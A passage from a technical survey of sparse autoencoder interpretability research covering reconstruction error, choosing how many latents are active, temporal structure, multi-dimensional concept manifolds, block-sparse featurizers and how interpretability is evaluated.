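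In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined SAE reconstruction errors in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. If an SAE leaves out certain directions, the missing part is a projection of the activation, so a linear map can predict it. They fitted such a map, and it explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. This linear part shrinks as dictionaries grow and cover more features, but their extrapolation suggests that some of it would remain even in very large SAEs. One would expect this if some directions are too dense for sparse latents to capture, and they suggest adding a low-rank dense channel for those directions.

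However, when such a channel is added to an existing SAE, its term UVx is a linear map of the activation, so it cannot remove the part of the error that the best linear map misses. In the middle layers of Gemma, this nonlinear error stayed about the same across SAEs of very different sizes with the same L0. It also harmed next-token prediction roughly in proportion to its size.

The nonlinear error does not seem to consist of sparse features that a larger dictionary would capture. A new SAE trained on it left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for one trained on the linear error, and its latents were somewhat less interpretable. The one-step encoder is not the main cause, because a multi-step search with the same dictionary lowered the total error by 3 to 5 per cent but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Part of the nonlinear error may come from the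 SAE itself, since the SAE's output predicted half of that error's variance in one test. The nonlinear error fell when the SAE had more active latents per token.

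## How many features should be active at once

Assuming that codes are sparse does not determine how sparse they should be. In a dictionary of 32,768 latents, a code with 20 active latents is sparse, and so is one with 200. Most researchers have treated the choice as a tradeoff. They train SAEs at several values of L0 and plot reconstruction error against L0. The error falls as L0 rises, and they judge the design with the lowest error at a given L0 to be the best. Users can pick any point on the curve, depending on how much accuracy they will give up for a sparser code.

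Lowering L0 changes the directions in the dictionary as well as removing latents from the code, contrary to the assumption behind this practice. David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso showed this in *Sparse but Wrong* by training BatchTopK SAEs with 50 latents on synthetic data made from 50 perpendicular features. The features' activity was correlated, and 11 were active on an average input. With an L0 of 11, the SAE learned every feature exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and with an L0 of 18, many latents were right but others were mixtures.

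### Why the wrong L0 mixes features

Suppose there are two perpendicular features of strength 1, and an SAE with two latents can activate only one latent per input. The table compares the correct dictionary with one that replaces the direction of feature 1 with the diagonal halfway between the two features.

| Features present | Share of inputs | Error, correct dictionary | Error, diagonal and feature 2 |
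|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 only | 20% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Feature 2 only | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 40% | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.4 | 0.1 |

When both features are present, the correct dictionary loses one of them entirely, so the wrong dictionary has a quarter as much error. In the earlier example with the activation (3, 4), merging lowered the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Here the number of active latents is fixed, and merging improves the reconstruction.

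Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved that this incentive exists whenever some inputs have more features than the SAE has active latents. To confirm it, they took five features with a true L0 of 2, started an SAE at the correct solution, and set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved the SAE away from it. When one feature was positively correlated with the other four, the latents for those four each picked up some of its direction. When the correlation was negative, they picked up a negative amount, and when there was no correlation, they picked up none. The researchers suggest that in a language model, a latent for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative component of Harry Potter.

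The proof does not explain the negative components, because it covers only SAEs without offsets, where the pull is always towards adding some of the missing feature. The negative components probably arise because the decoder's offset adds an average amount of the missing feature on every input. A latent that is active mostly when this feature is absent then has to subtract that amount.

An L0 that is too high causes mixing for a different reason. If an SAE can activate more latents than there are features present, the limit no longer rules out wrong dictionaries. In the extreme case, with all 50 latents active, many different sets of 50 directions could reconstruct the data perfectly.

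Plots of reconstruction error against L0 can therefore lead a researcher to reject the true features in favour of mixtures. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73, while an SAE with the true features and the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Mixtures learned at a low L0 are also hard to undo. When L0 started at 20 and fell to 11 during training, the SAE still found the right features, but when it started at 2 and rose to 11, many latents stayed wrong.

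An average toy feature is active on about a fifth of inputs, which is probably far more often than most features in a language model. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, including nested and correlated ones, and an average of 34 active at once. The paper's SAEs had 4,096 latents and L0 values from 15 to 45. Raising L0 made latents miss their features less often but activate on the wrong inputs more often. No SAE had an average F1 above about 0.88 at any L0, while probes trained with the correct answers reached 0.97. Reconstruction was again a poor guide to how well an SAE matched the features, because matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed best but matched the features poorly, and Matryoshka SAEs did the reverse.

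The right L0 also depends on the size of the dictionary, and even the right L0 is not enough to recover the features. When the researchers gave an SAE only 25 latents for the 50 toy features, the best L0 was about 7.6, which is the average number of the 25 most common features active at once. Even at that L0, the SAE still mixed some features together.

### Finding the right L0 in a language model

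Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, but mixing should be detectable in the dictionary. If many latents contain some of the same common feature, their directions become more alike. For example, two latents for perpendicular features, each with a component of 0.3 along a third, have a cosine similarity of 0.09 instead of 0. *Sparse but Wrong* averages the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents. On the 50 toy features, this average was lowest when L0 was 11.

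They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both models, the average similarity rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs near that point also did best on a benchmark of over 100 classification tasks, where a classifier can use only a few latents. For layer 12 of Gemma, they put the right L0 at 200 to 250, but most of the public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100. Google's Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs for newer Gemma models, has L0 targets of 10 to 20, 30 to 60 and 60 to 150, according to the model card *gemma scope 2 4b it*, though the best value for Gemma-2-2B may not apply to those models.

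The figure of 200 is less certain than the toy results. In layer 5 of Gemma, the similarity was nearly flat over a wide range of L0, so the researchers recommend using the measure to rule out values that are clearly too low, not to find an exact optimum. The measure also assumes that the correct directions are nearly perpendicular. Prieto and colleagues' networks gave correlated words overlapping directions, and if language models do the same, the dictionary with the least overlap is not the correct one. The classification results are separate evidence, because scores fell on both sides of the peak, and additional active latents would not have lowered them if they only added information. Further evidence comes from Peng and colleagues, who found that parent concepts stopped disappearing from medium-sized SAEs once these had more active latents.

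An L0 of 200 would still be consistent with the descriptive claim, because 200 latents are only 0.6 per cent of the dictionary. But the recovery and readability claims would conflict. If SAEs need 200 active latents to find the model's features, people have to read 200 labels instead of 30 to know what one token's activation contains.

### One number for every latent and token

An L0 that is right on average may still be wrong for particular latents. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that some latents had become purer while others had become more mixed. They suspect that JumpReLU SAEs classify text better than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0 because each JumpReLU latent has its own threshold.

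Tokens also differ in how many latents they need. BatchTopK lets some tokens use more latents than others, but *SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) argues that this variation is largely incidental, since several high scores may come from redundant latents instead of several concepts. In SoftSAE, a small network takes each activation and predicts how many latents it needs, and the training loss discourages an average above a chosen budget. The network predicted fewer latents for pictures of one object on a plain background than for pictures of several objects.

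*AdaptiveK* (2025) calculates the number of active latents from an estimate of the text's complexity, so complex texts receive more latents by design. SoftSAE's numbers are more informative because they are learned. But SoftSAE learns them by reducing reconstruction error, which also rewards latents that mix features, so they may not equal the number of features present.

### Activations that depend on earlier text

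A token's activation also contains information about the text before it. If this information accumulates, later tokens should need more latents than earlier ones. Lubana and colleagues tested this by estimating the intrinsic dimension of activations, which is roughly the number of independent ways they vary. They made a separate estimate for each position they examined, using activations from many texts. The dimension rose steadily with position in two language models but stayed nearly constant in artificial data with unchanging statistics.

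This is indirect evidence that the number of active features grows. Later tokens follow more varied contexts, which could raise the estimate even if each token had no more active features. The growth may also stop. *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (2025) used a different measure of dimension and varied how much context Pythia-1B was given. The dimension rose from about 3 to about 8 as the context grew to 32 tokens, then fell to about 6.5 with longer contexts, perhaps because the model treated some of the extra context as redundant.

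Lubana and colleagues also found that a weighted sum of the 500 preceding activations could explain up to 80 per cent of the variance in the current one. They chose the weights after seeing the current activation, so this is not quite a prediction. Some of the fit is also automatic, because 500 random directions in a layer with 2,304 neurons would explain about 22 per cent of the variance even if the activations had no structure. But 80 per cent is far more than that, so neighbouring activations have much in common.

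The usual SAE prior ignores this because it treats tokens as independent. It also sets the same expected number of active latents at the fifth token and the five-hundredth. Codes for different tokens can still be related, since similar activations usually produce similar codes, but the SAE cannot use the previous token to decide whether a latent is active when the current activation is ambiguous. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the latents of standard SAEs show structure over time that the SAEs do not explicitly model.

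### Why neighbouring activations can get different latents

Similar activations may receive quite different codes if the limit on active latents is too low. Suppose activations of length 1 lie in a plane, and an SAE has latents with directions at 40 and 50 degrees but can activate only one per input. It encodes an activation at 44 degrees with the first latent and one at 46 degrees with the second. The two activations have a cosine similarity of 0.999, but their codes have a cosine similarity of zero. If the SAE instead had directions at 0 and 90 degrees and could activate both latents, the codes would be (0.72, 0.69) and (0.69, 0.72), which are as similar as the activations.

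Lubana and colleagues proved a general version. Any fixed set of k latents covers at most k dimensions, so if activations near some point vary in more than k dimensions, an SAE can reconstruct them accurately only by switching between different sets of latents. This switching breaks up any concept that varies continuously across the region. If the dimension grows over the course of a text, as they found, a limit on active latents that is high enough at the start could be too low later.

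### Separating the predictable from the new

In response, Lubana and colleagues built Temporal Feature Analysis, which applies the sparsity limit only to the part of an activation that can't be predicted from the earlier text. It processes each activation in four steps.

1. An attention layer compares the current activation with the earlier ones and forms a weighted average of information from them. This gives the predictable code, which has no limit on active latents.
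2. The dictionary turns this code into a vector, and the method subtracts that vector from the activation.
3. An ordinary TopK or BatchTopK encoder gives the remainder a sparse code, the novel code.
4. The dictionary rebuilds the activation from the sum of the two codes.

The design resembles the earlier proposal to put a small dense part beside a sparse dictionary, except that here the dense part comes mostly from earlier tokens. On web text, it explained 79 per cent of the variance in Gemma-2-2B's activations, the same as a BatchTopK SAE. But its total code was not sparse, so the two were not compared at equal L0.

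The predictable part made up 74 to 81 per cent of the reconstruction by length. Lubana and colleagues compare this with the 80 per cent of variance that context could account for, but length and variance are different quantities. The predictable part alone explained only 11 to 17 per cent of the variance, compared with 64 to 66 per cent for the novel part. Much of the predictable part may therefore be a large component that hardly changes from token to token.

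The two codes did separate slow changes from fast ones. Lubana and colleagues split the activations along each text into a slowly changing half and a quickly changing half. They then measured how closely the pattern of similarities between tokens in each code matched the pattern in each half, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The predictable code scored 0.75 on the slow half and 0.18 on the fast half, while the novel code scored 0.19 and 0.75. Ordinary SAEs scored about 0.36 and 0.54, so they captured both kinds of change, but the fast changes better.

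To test whether the slow part follows a text's content, the researchers had GPT-5 write 50 stories with clear boundaries between events. The predictable codes of two tokens were much more similar if both came from the same event, while SAE codes and novel codes generally showed little similarity between tokens. Some of this difference is expected anyway, because tokens in the same event are closer together and averages over earlier text change slowly. Comparing only pairs of tokens the same distance apart would remove that effect. But the similarities formed distinct blocks that matched the events, which would not happen if similarity simply faded with distance.

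Another test used garden-path sentences, which lead readers towards a wrong interpretation. In "The old man the boat", readers take "man" for a noun until the end of the sentence shows that it is a verb. Lubana and colleagues grouped the words by the similarity of their codes. The groups matched the correct grammar when they used the predictable codes, and the misleading grammar when they used the SAE codes. They also compared 50 such sentences with unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". The similarities between the codes for subject, verb and object were almost the same in both versions for the predictable codes, but changed sharply for the SAE codes.

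They interpret this stability to mean that the predictable code preserves the possible readings. It could also mean that the code is insensitive to the difference. Gemma reads from left to right, so its activation at "man" cannot reflect the later words "the boat", and an average of earlier text might look much the same in both versions.

An experiment that changed the model's activations gives more direct evidence. The researchers assigned an ordinary word to each point on a small graph, then gave Gemma a long list of the words produced by moving at random between connected points. After enough words, Gemma's predictions followed the connections, which it could have learned only from the list. The predictable codes reproduced the graph's layout, while the other codes did so only partly. When the researchers used the predictable codes to replace one point with another in the model's final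 activation, its next-word predictions changed as expected for four of the nine points. None of the other codes allowed such changes.

Temporal Feature Analysis keeps the sparsity and independence assumptions, but only for the novel code. This code is as sparse as an ordinary SAE's, and its latents can be labelled in the same way, for example as optimism or slang. The predictable code uses many latents at once, so researchers study it through similarities between tokens rather than by reading its latents one by one. It is still simple in another sense, because its attention patterns could be described with few dimensions.

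*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) keeps the whole code sparse instead. It reserves some latents for high-level information and adds a training loss that makes their activations similar on neighbouring tokens and different across texts. The remaining latents can change at every token. The method retains a short list of labels but assumes that high-level concepts change slowly.

How much the slow part matters also depends on the layer. Lubana and colleagues had their best results about halfway through the models. About 80 per cent of the way through Llama, the novel part accounted for most of the reconstruction, perhaps because the model discards context no longer needed to predict the next word. They suggest that the assumptions behind ordinary SAEs may be right for deep layers but not for earlier ones.

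## Concepts that occupy several dimensions

An ordinary latent has one fixed direction, so its value can represent only how strongly a concept is present. Many concepts also vary in other ways. A colour has a hue, a curve in a picture has an orientation, and a day has a place in the week. If a model represents hue as a position on a circle, a single direction cannot capture it, because a circle spans two dimensions. Researchers call such a curve or surface a concept manifold.

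### Circles for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one direction. Two directions that often appear together may just be two ordinary features, so the researchers required a feature to be irreducible, meaning that no choice of axes splits it into parts that vary independently, like latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, like breeds of dog. A circle of radius 1 centred at the origin meets this definition. If a point's horizontal coordinate is 0.6, its vertical coordinate must be 0.8 or −0.8, so the two are not independent, and both are non-zero at nearly every point.

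The researchers expected an SAE to cover such a feature with many latents that point in similar directions, so they grouped latents by cosine similarity and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the activations rebuilt from three of the groups formed circles, one with the days of the week in order, one with the months, and one with the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months.

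Two larger models also used the circles. Mistral 7B correctly completed 31 of 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", and Llama 3 8B correctly completed 29. Engels and colleagues replaced one day's point on the circle with another's and set the rest of that token's activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation. When they tried other points in the plane, Mistral's answer depended on the point's angle. However, they found few other interpretable examples, and could not tell whether few exist or their method had missed them.

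It is less clear that the circle is continuous. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B by moving an early activation around the circle in equal steps. The model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. Clock times shifted the activation by at most about 6 degrees, about as much as phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by about a minute.

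Gupta and colleagues conclude that the circle consists of seven separate states. If so, seven ordinary latents, one for each day, could describe it with only one active at a time, and the order of the days would appear only in the angles between the latents' directions. They note that days are discrete, so a continuous concept such as colour may behave differently.

### A curve that counts characters

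Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) give a clearer case of a continuous quantity in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width, which requires tracking how many characters the current line already contains. They averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. These averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions held 95 per cent of their variance. Replacing only the part of the activations in these six dimensions with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

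A curve is a good compromise for such a quantity, because giving each count its own perpendicular direction would use 150 dimensions, while a single straight line would make neighbouring counts too hard to tell apart. A linear readout still explained 98.5 per cent of the variance in the count, so a concept can have an accurate linear readout even if it occupies more than one direction.

A sparse dictionary with 10 million latents first revealed the curve. Ten of the latents covered the character count, each active over a range, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65. Two or three were active at a time, and together the ten closely reconstructed the whole curve. One-direction latents can therefore describe a manifold quite well, and in this case people could interpret them.

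But the latents made the model's computation look more complicated. To compute how much room is left, the model compares the current count with the line width. Geometrically, it rotates one curve to line up with the other at a fixed offset. If ten latents represent the count and ten represent the width, the same comparison becomes up to a hundred pairwise interactions. Gurnee and colleagues call this a complexity tax. The geometric description avoids it, but they could find that description only because they knew which quantity to look for.

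### Why a sparsity penalty cuts up a circle

Suppose a model represents hue as a point on a circle of radius 1, with every hue equally common. Four latents, pointing right, up, left and down, can reconstruct every point exactly with at most two active at once. The table shows what happens when an SAE spaces more latents evenly around the circle.

| Latents | Angle between neighbours | Average L1, exact reconstruction | Average squared error, one active latent |
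|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1.27 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 45° | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| 24 | 15° | 1.01 | 0.006 |

Every increase in either kind of sparsity lowers the loss, so training favors replacing a few broad latents with many narrow ones, such as one for orange-red and another for orange. This resembles feature splitting, except that hue has no smallest parts at which the splitting should stop. No latent represents hue itself, and a reader would not know from the labels alone that the latents form a circle.

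The choice of latents is also arbitrary. Rotating all eight by 10 degrees gives an equally good set, so two training runs may learn different latents. Gerasimov and colleagues found that synthetic features in a plane were unstable across seeds in much the same way.

### Whether manifolds use up the dictionary

Latents that each cover a small part of a manifold take up places in the dictionary that rarer concepts could use. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) treats training as dividing latents among features. Another latent on a common manifold reduces the loss a little on many inputs, while a latent for a rare feature reduces it a lot on a few.

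Suppose that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and that giving a feature n latents makes its loss proportional to 1/n^β. If β is larger than α, the number of features the SAE finds grows in proportion to its size. If β is smaller, the number grows only as the size raised to the power (1 + β)/(1 + α). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, that power is 0.7, so an SAE ten times as large finds about five times as many features. In one simulation, only the most common feature was a manifold, yet an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

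Nobody knows α or β for a real model, and Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs have this problem. Their best evidence against it comes from SAEs trained on points whose distance from the origin varies, as it would if a concept varied in strength. The loss of these SAEs stopped falling at about two latents per dimension.

The encoder probably explains this. A ReLU latent with a high threshold can cover a narrow arc of a circle. But a point 60 degrees away from the latent's direction and twice as far from the center gets the same score as a point along that direction. So when points vary in strength, meaning their distance from the center, the threshold no longer selects an arc. TopK compares latents with one another, so it may still divide up the circle. The researchers report this experiment only for ReLU and JumpReLU.

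They also looked for latents with nearly parallel directions in SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, since many latents on one manifold should have them, but found few. In SAEs for the image model InceptionV1, a sizeable share of latents had a near-parallel neighbour, though some of these may be duplicates.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. The SAE captures the manifold if the same small group of latents, no larger than the number of dimensions in the manifold's subspace, reconstructs every point. It shatters the manifold if different latents cover different parts with almost no overlap. Dilution is the intermediate case, in which many overlapping latents together reconstruct the manifold and no small group is enough.

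An ideal sparse decoder provably captures a manifold if the dictionary contains a suitable group of latents and its directions are close enough to perpendicular. For a subspace with k dimensions, this condition requires the cosine similarity between any two directions in the dictionary to be below 1/(2k − 1), which is 1/3 for a circle and 1/11 for the six-dimensional counting curve. Latents spaced 15 degrees apart around a circle have a similarity of 0.97, so a dictionary that has already split the circle into latents like these doesn't meet the condition.

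In synthetic data with 48 manifolds in 128 dimensions, TopK SAEs captured the manifolds best with about four active latents. They shattered the manifolds with fewer and diluted them with more. Five kinds of SAE were then trained on Llama-3.1-8B, with an L0 between 64 and 256, and tested on concepts such as colour, temperature and age. Adding latents kept improving the reconstruction of these concepts' manifolds well beyond their number of dimensions, which is the sign of dilution.

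Some of this may not be a failure. Most of the SAEs represented calendar years with some latents that depended on the last digit and others that depended on the decade. Splitting a year into a decade and a digit is sensible, and the model may represent years this way too.

If an SAE has scattered a manifold over many latents, researchers can try to regroup those latents afterwards. Bhalla and colleagues fitted a statistical model of which latents tend to be active together and which exclude each other. They tested it on the three latents most relevant to each of colour, days and temperature, and it separated the concepts clearly, while cosine similarity, which Engels and colleagues had used, did not. Applied to a whole SAE, the method also found an unexpected group that tracked how uncertain a scientific measurement was. Bhalla and colleagues still call such grouping a workaround, because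 latents that respond to several manifolds make the groups less clear.

### Blocks instead of directions

The alternative is to build the manifold into the dictionary from the start. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, assume that an activation is a sum of a few points, each on a different low-dimensional manifold:

x = D₁z₁ + D₂z₂ + D₃z₃ + … + noise.

Each D is now a group of b directions, called a block, and each z is a list of b numbers that gives a position within the block. For most blocks, all b numbers are zero. With b = 1, this is an ordinary SAE that allows negative values. With b = 2, one block can hold the whole hue circle. Fel and colleagues call the method a block-sparse featurizer. They borrowed block sparsity from statistics and signal processing, where it is much older than SAEs.

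The penalty follows from a prior, as it does for single latents. Suppose each block is inactive with probability 1 − π, and otherwise its position is equally likely to be anywhere in a ball of radius R. The most probable code then minimises

‖x − Dz‖² + λ × (number of active blocks), with λ = 2σ² log(V(1 − π)/π),

where V is the volume of the ball. This is the penalty from the earlier on-or-off prior with V added. It makes an active block expensive but puts no price on where the activation lies inside it, so the code is sparse across concepts and dense within each one. Gärdenfors's theory of human concepts suggested the same arrangement.

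For example, with π = 0.001 and R = 10, the logarithm is 9.9 for a single direction, 12.7 for a block of two and 15.2 for a block of three. One block of two is therefore penalized much less than two separate directions, which total 19.8, but a third dimension is justified only if it improves the reconstruction enough to offset the added penalty.

### Choosing blocks by their length

The method decides which blocks are active by comparing the lengths of their score vectors. Suppose three blocks of two numbers each have the scores (3, 4), (0, 4.5) and (1, 1). Their lengths are 5, 4.5 and 1.4, so if the method can keep only one block, it keeps (3, 4) whole. A rule that kept the two largest individual numbers would keep 4.5 and 4, and would lose the first block's other coordinate, 3.

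Length is the right measure of a feature's presence because the axes inside a block are arbitrary. Rotating them can change a point's coordinates from (3, 4) to (5, 0) without moving the point. This lowers an L1 penalty from 7 to 5, but the length stays 5. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), which compares blocks with SAEs in models that control robots, adds that the numbers in a block have to switch on together. Otherwise the length would no longer measure the presence of one feature.

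Fel and colleagues built three versions. The Vanilla version learns its encoder and decoder separately and keeps the k longest blocks. The Grassmannian version also keeps the k longest blocks, but it encodes and decodes with the same directions and makes the directions within each block perpendicular. The Group Lasso version shrinks every block's length and removes the blocks that reach zero. All three allow negative values, because excluding them would confine a two-dimensional block to a quarter of its plane.

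### Reading presence and position

A block's length shows how strongly the concept is present, much like the value of an ordinary latent, and its position shows which form the concept takes. If a hue block contains (2, 0) for one patch of an image and (0, 2) for another, the concept is equally present in both, but the hues are a quarter of the circle apart.

The axes are arbitrary, so the individual numbers mean little. Fel and colleagues collect a block's contributions over many inputs and find the perpendicular directions along which those contributions vary most. They then colour each patch of an image by its position along the first three of these directions. In the image model DINOv3, one block was active on rabbits' faces, and the colours separated the eyes from the nose.

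Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that an activation's angle and its distance from the centre can have separate meanings in language models too. When a text left it unclear which of two days was right, the activation usually stayed near the angle of one of them but moved closer to the centre. The angle indicated the day, and the distance from the centre reflected how clearly the text identified it.

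### Recovering known manifolds

Fel and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data generated from 128 known features, half of them single directions and half curved shapes such as circles, spheres and spirals. Each input was the sum of four features. They matched each feature to one block and measured how much of the feature's variance that block explained. The three versions of the method scored between 0.93 and 0.97, and a method given the true subspaces scored 0.99.

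A TopK SAE scored about 0.53. For each feature, the test counted only the best-fitting latents, up to the number of dimensions in the feature. This SAE allowed negative values, so two latents could in principle have represented a circle. But if the SAE had spread the circle across eight latents, the test would have counted only two of them. The low score therefore shows that the SAE scattered the features across latents, but doesn't show that it lost the information.

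### Fewer bits to name the active parts

With blocks, it also takes fewer bits to specify which directions in the dictionary are active. Suppose a dictionary has 3,000 directions, and 30 are active on an input. There are about 10⁷² ways to choose 30 out of 3,000, so identifying them takes about 239 bits (log₂ of that number). If the same directions form 1,000 blocks of three, and 10 blocks are active, identifying the blocks takes about 78 bits. Both codes have 30 numbers, but the blocks rule out most combinations of directions in advance.

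This comparison assumes that the SAE uses three directions for every concept. An SAE that cuts each concept into narrow pieces might use only one latent per active concept. Naming 10 active latents out of 3,000 takes about 94 bits, and the code then has 10 numbers to transmit instead of 30, but it leaves a larger error. A fair comparison therefore has to count the bits for the active set, the numbers, the remaining error and the dictionary together.

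Fel and colleagues did this for DINOv3, with 96 settings for each version and blocks of up to 32 directions. They allowed an error of 20 per cent of the variance, since degrading the activations by that much hardly affected image classification. The Grassmannian version needed fewer bits with blocks than with single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity they tried, and the best blocks had two to four directions. For the Vanilla version, the best size ranged from one to three, so in some settings blocks had no advantage. They describe the minima as shallow and trust the general trend more than any exact block size.

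### How many dimensions a concept has

A block may not use all its directions. Fel and colleagues measured how many it uses with the stable rank, which is 3 for a block that varies equally along three directions and hardly increases if the block also varies slightly along others. The average stable rank levelled off between two and four, even when blocks had 16 directions. They conclude that a typical DINOv3 concept has about three dimensions.

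That number depends on the measure. Vanilla and Grassmannian blocks with 16 directions used about ten of them when measured by effective rank, which gives more weight to weak directions. Both measures count the dimensions of the flat space containing a manifold, so a circle counts as two-dimensional even though a single angle describes each point on it.

Blocks may also contain more than one concept. Suppose a model has separate directions for dogs and labradors. Putting both in one block reduces the number of active blocks from two to one, so the incentive that leads to absorption also favors grouping related features. This is less harmful than absorption because the block keeps both directions and a reader can still find them. But some of the two to four dimensions may then come from ordinary features that often occur together, and the bit count cannot distinguish these from a true manifold.

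### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

The most convincing example comes from InceptionV1, an older image model whose curve-detecting neurons researchers have studied closely. Each neuron responds to curves at some orientations. Researchers later used an SAE to find latents that fill gaps in the orientations the neurons cover, but each latent still covers only a small range. Fel and colleagues found a single block that was active for curves at every orientation.

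They gave this block 16 directions and rotated a curve through a full turn. The block's contribution was mostly a sum of three circular motions. One went round once per turn and accounted for 59 per cent of the variance, one went round twice (18 per cent) and one went round three times (12 per cent). The motion that goes round twice returns to its starting point after half a turn, so it is the same whether the curve is upright or upside down. This explains why some curve neurons respond equally to both.

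Any repeating pattern is a sum of such motions, so the researchers checked whether noise could have produced these. They passed a signal with only the simplest motion, plus matching noise, through the same block, and each faster motion then accounted for only about 0.04 per cent of the variance. The pattern therefore comes from InceptionV1 rather than the block, but this does not show that InceptionV1 uses the curve manifold as one unit.

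### Objections to blocks

The synthetic test favours blocks because Fel and colleagues generated the data as sums of points in low-dimensional subspaces, which is what their method assumes. The test shows that the method works if this assumption is true, as similar tests do for SAEs. The results for DINOv3 and InceptionV1 are better evidence that the assumption is at least partly true for image models.

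Some of that evidence also gives blocks an advantage. A single block detected image classes better than a single latent did, but the researchers had fitted a direction inside the block for each class. In another experiment, they lit twelve 3D models from different angles, and the length of one block closely followed the amount of light. Brightness is one number, so an ordinary latent could in principle have tracked it too.

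*Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) points out that training may not produce a manifold even when a block has room for one, and examines whether labelled objects in images can help gather a concept into one group. A fixed block size is another limitation. Hindupur and colleagues showed that TopK SAEs are built on the assumption that every concept needs the same number of latents. Using blocks of equal size brings back a similar assumption.

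The case for using blocks is much weaker in language models. Bhalla and colleagues showed that SAEs dilute manifolds in Llama, but not that blocks would do better. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes a similar method, which Fel and colleagues describe as applied to language models. It proves that, under its assumptions, one block can hold a whole feature and the best solution recovers the feature's subspace. But Fel and colleagues suspect that plain blocks are a poor match for language and video, where activations also have structure over time.

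Blocks are also harder to label, because each one needs a description of what it detects and a map of what its positions mean. The map may have no natural axes. When Fel and colleagues moved through a block for hats in the image generator SDXL, nearby positions gave similar hats, but neither axis of their grid had a clear meaning. A map may also be smooth in places where the model has no concept, as the weekday circle shows.

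Blocks affect the readability claim by leaving fewer units to read but more to understand about each. They also limit the recovery claim, because a method can at best recover a block's subspace, not particular axes inside it.

The descriptive claim survives, but sparsity now applies to whole concepts rather than to the separate directions that a concept occupies. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) assumes that each concept in a dictionary has its own low-dimensional subspace and that only a few concepts are present in any one activation.

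## Tests of sparse features against simple and random baselines

A dictionary of single directions or blocks helps interpretability only if people can understand its units. This readability claim is the easiest of the three to test, because researchers can ask a person or a language model what a unit responds to and then check the answer.

### Word intrusion

Jonathan Chang and colleagues introduced the intruder test that Subramanian and colleagues used for SPINE. They developed it in 2009 for topic models, which sort the words in a collection of texts into themes. Murphy and colleagues applied it to sparse word vectors in 2012, and Subramanian and colleagues adopted their way of choosing the intruder. The intruder had to rank in the bottom half of the dimension being tested but in the top tenth of another, so that it had a strong meaning of its own. Three people answered each question, and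 the majority answer counted.

The table shows how often they found the intruder. The middle row is the earlier method of Faruqui and colleagues.

| Word vectors | Made from GloVe | Made from word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| Original dense vectors | 23% | 26% |
| Sparse coding | 28% | 42% |
| SPINE | 68% | 75% |

Both sparse methods produced 1,000 dimensions, but one barely improved on the dense GloVe vectors, so sparsity alone does not make dimensions readable. Part of SPINE's lead may come from tuning. Subramanian and colleagues chose its settings using an automatic measure of coherence that tracks human judgment, but they ran the other method with the settings its creators recommended.

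The test also covers only the four words with the highest values, so a dimension can pass even if its weaker values follow no pattern. *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) still calls the test the de facto evaluation for word vectors, and reports that SPINE and a rival method with 4,708 dimensions did about equally well on it.

### How language models score explanations

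An SAE has too many latents for people to test, so researchers now use language models to do it. Bills and colleagues (2023) had one model read texts on which a neuron was active and write an explanation. Another model, given only that explanation, predicted the neuron's activity on other texts, and the explanation's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) replaced the prediction task with ones that take less compute. In detection, a judge model uses the explanation to pick out the texts that activate a latent. In fuzzing, the judge is given texts with certain words marked and decides whether those words activated the latent.

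These tests can favour rarely active latents. Suppose a latent is active on texts about labradors, which are 1 per cent of all texts, but is labelled "dogs", which fits 2 per cent. The judge sees 50 texts that activate the latent and 50 random ones that don't. All of the first 50 fit the label, and only about 1 per cent of the others do, so the judge is right 99.5 per cent of the time. Suppose another latent is active on 20 per cent of texts and its label fits 40 per cent. A quarter of the texts that don't activate it also fit the label, so accuracy falls to 87.5 per cent, even though the two labels are equally bad, each fitting twice as many texts as activate its latent.

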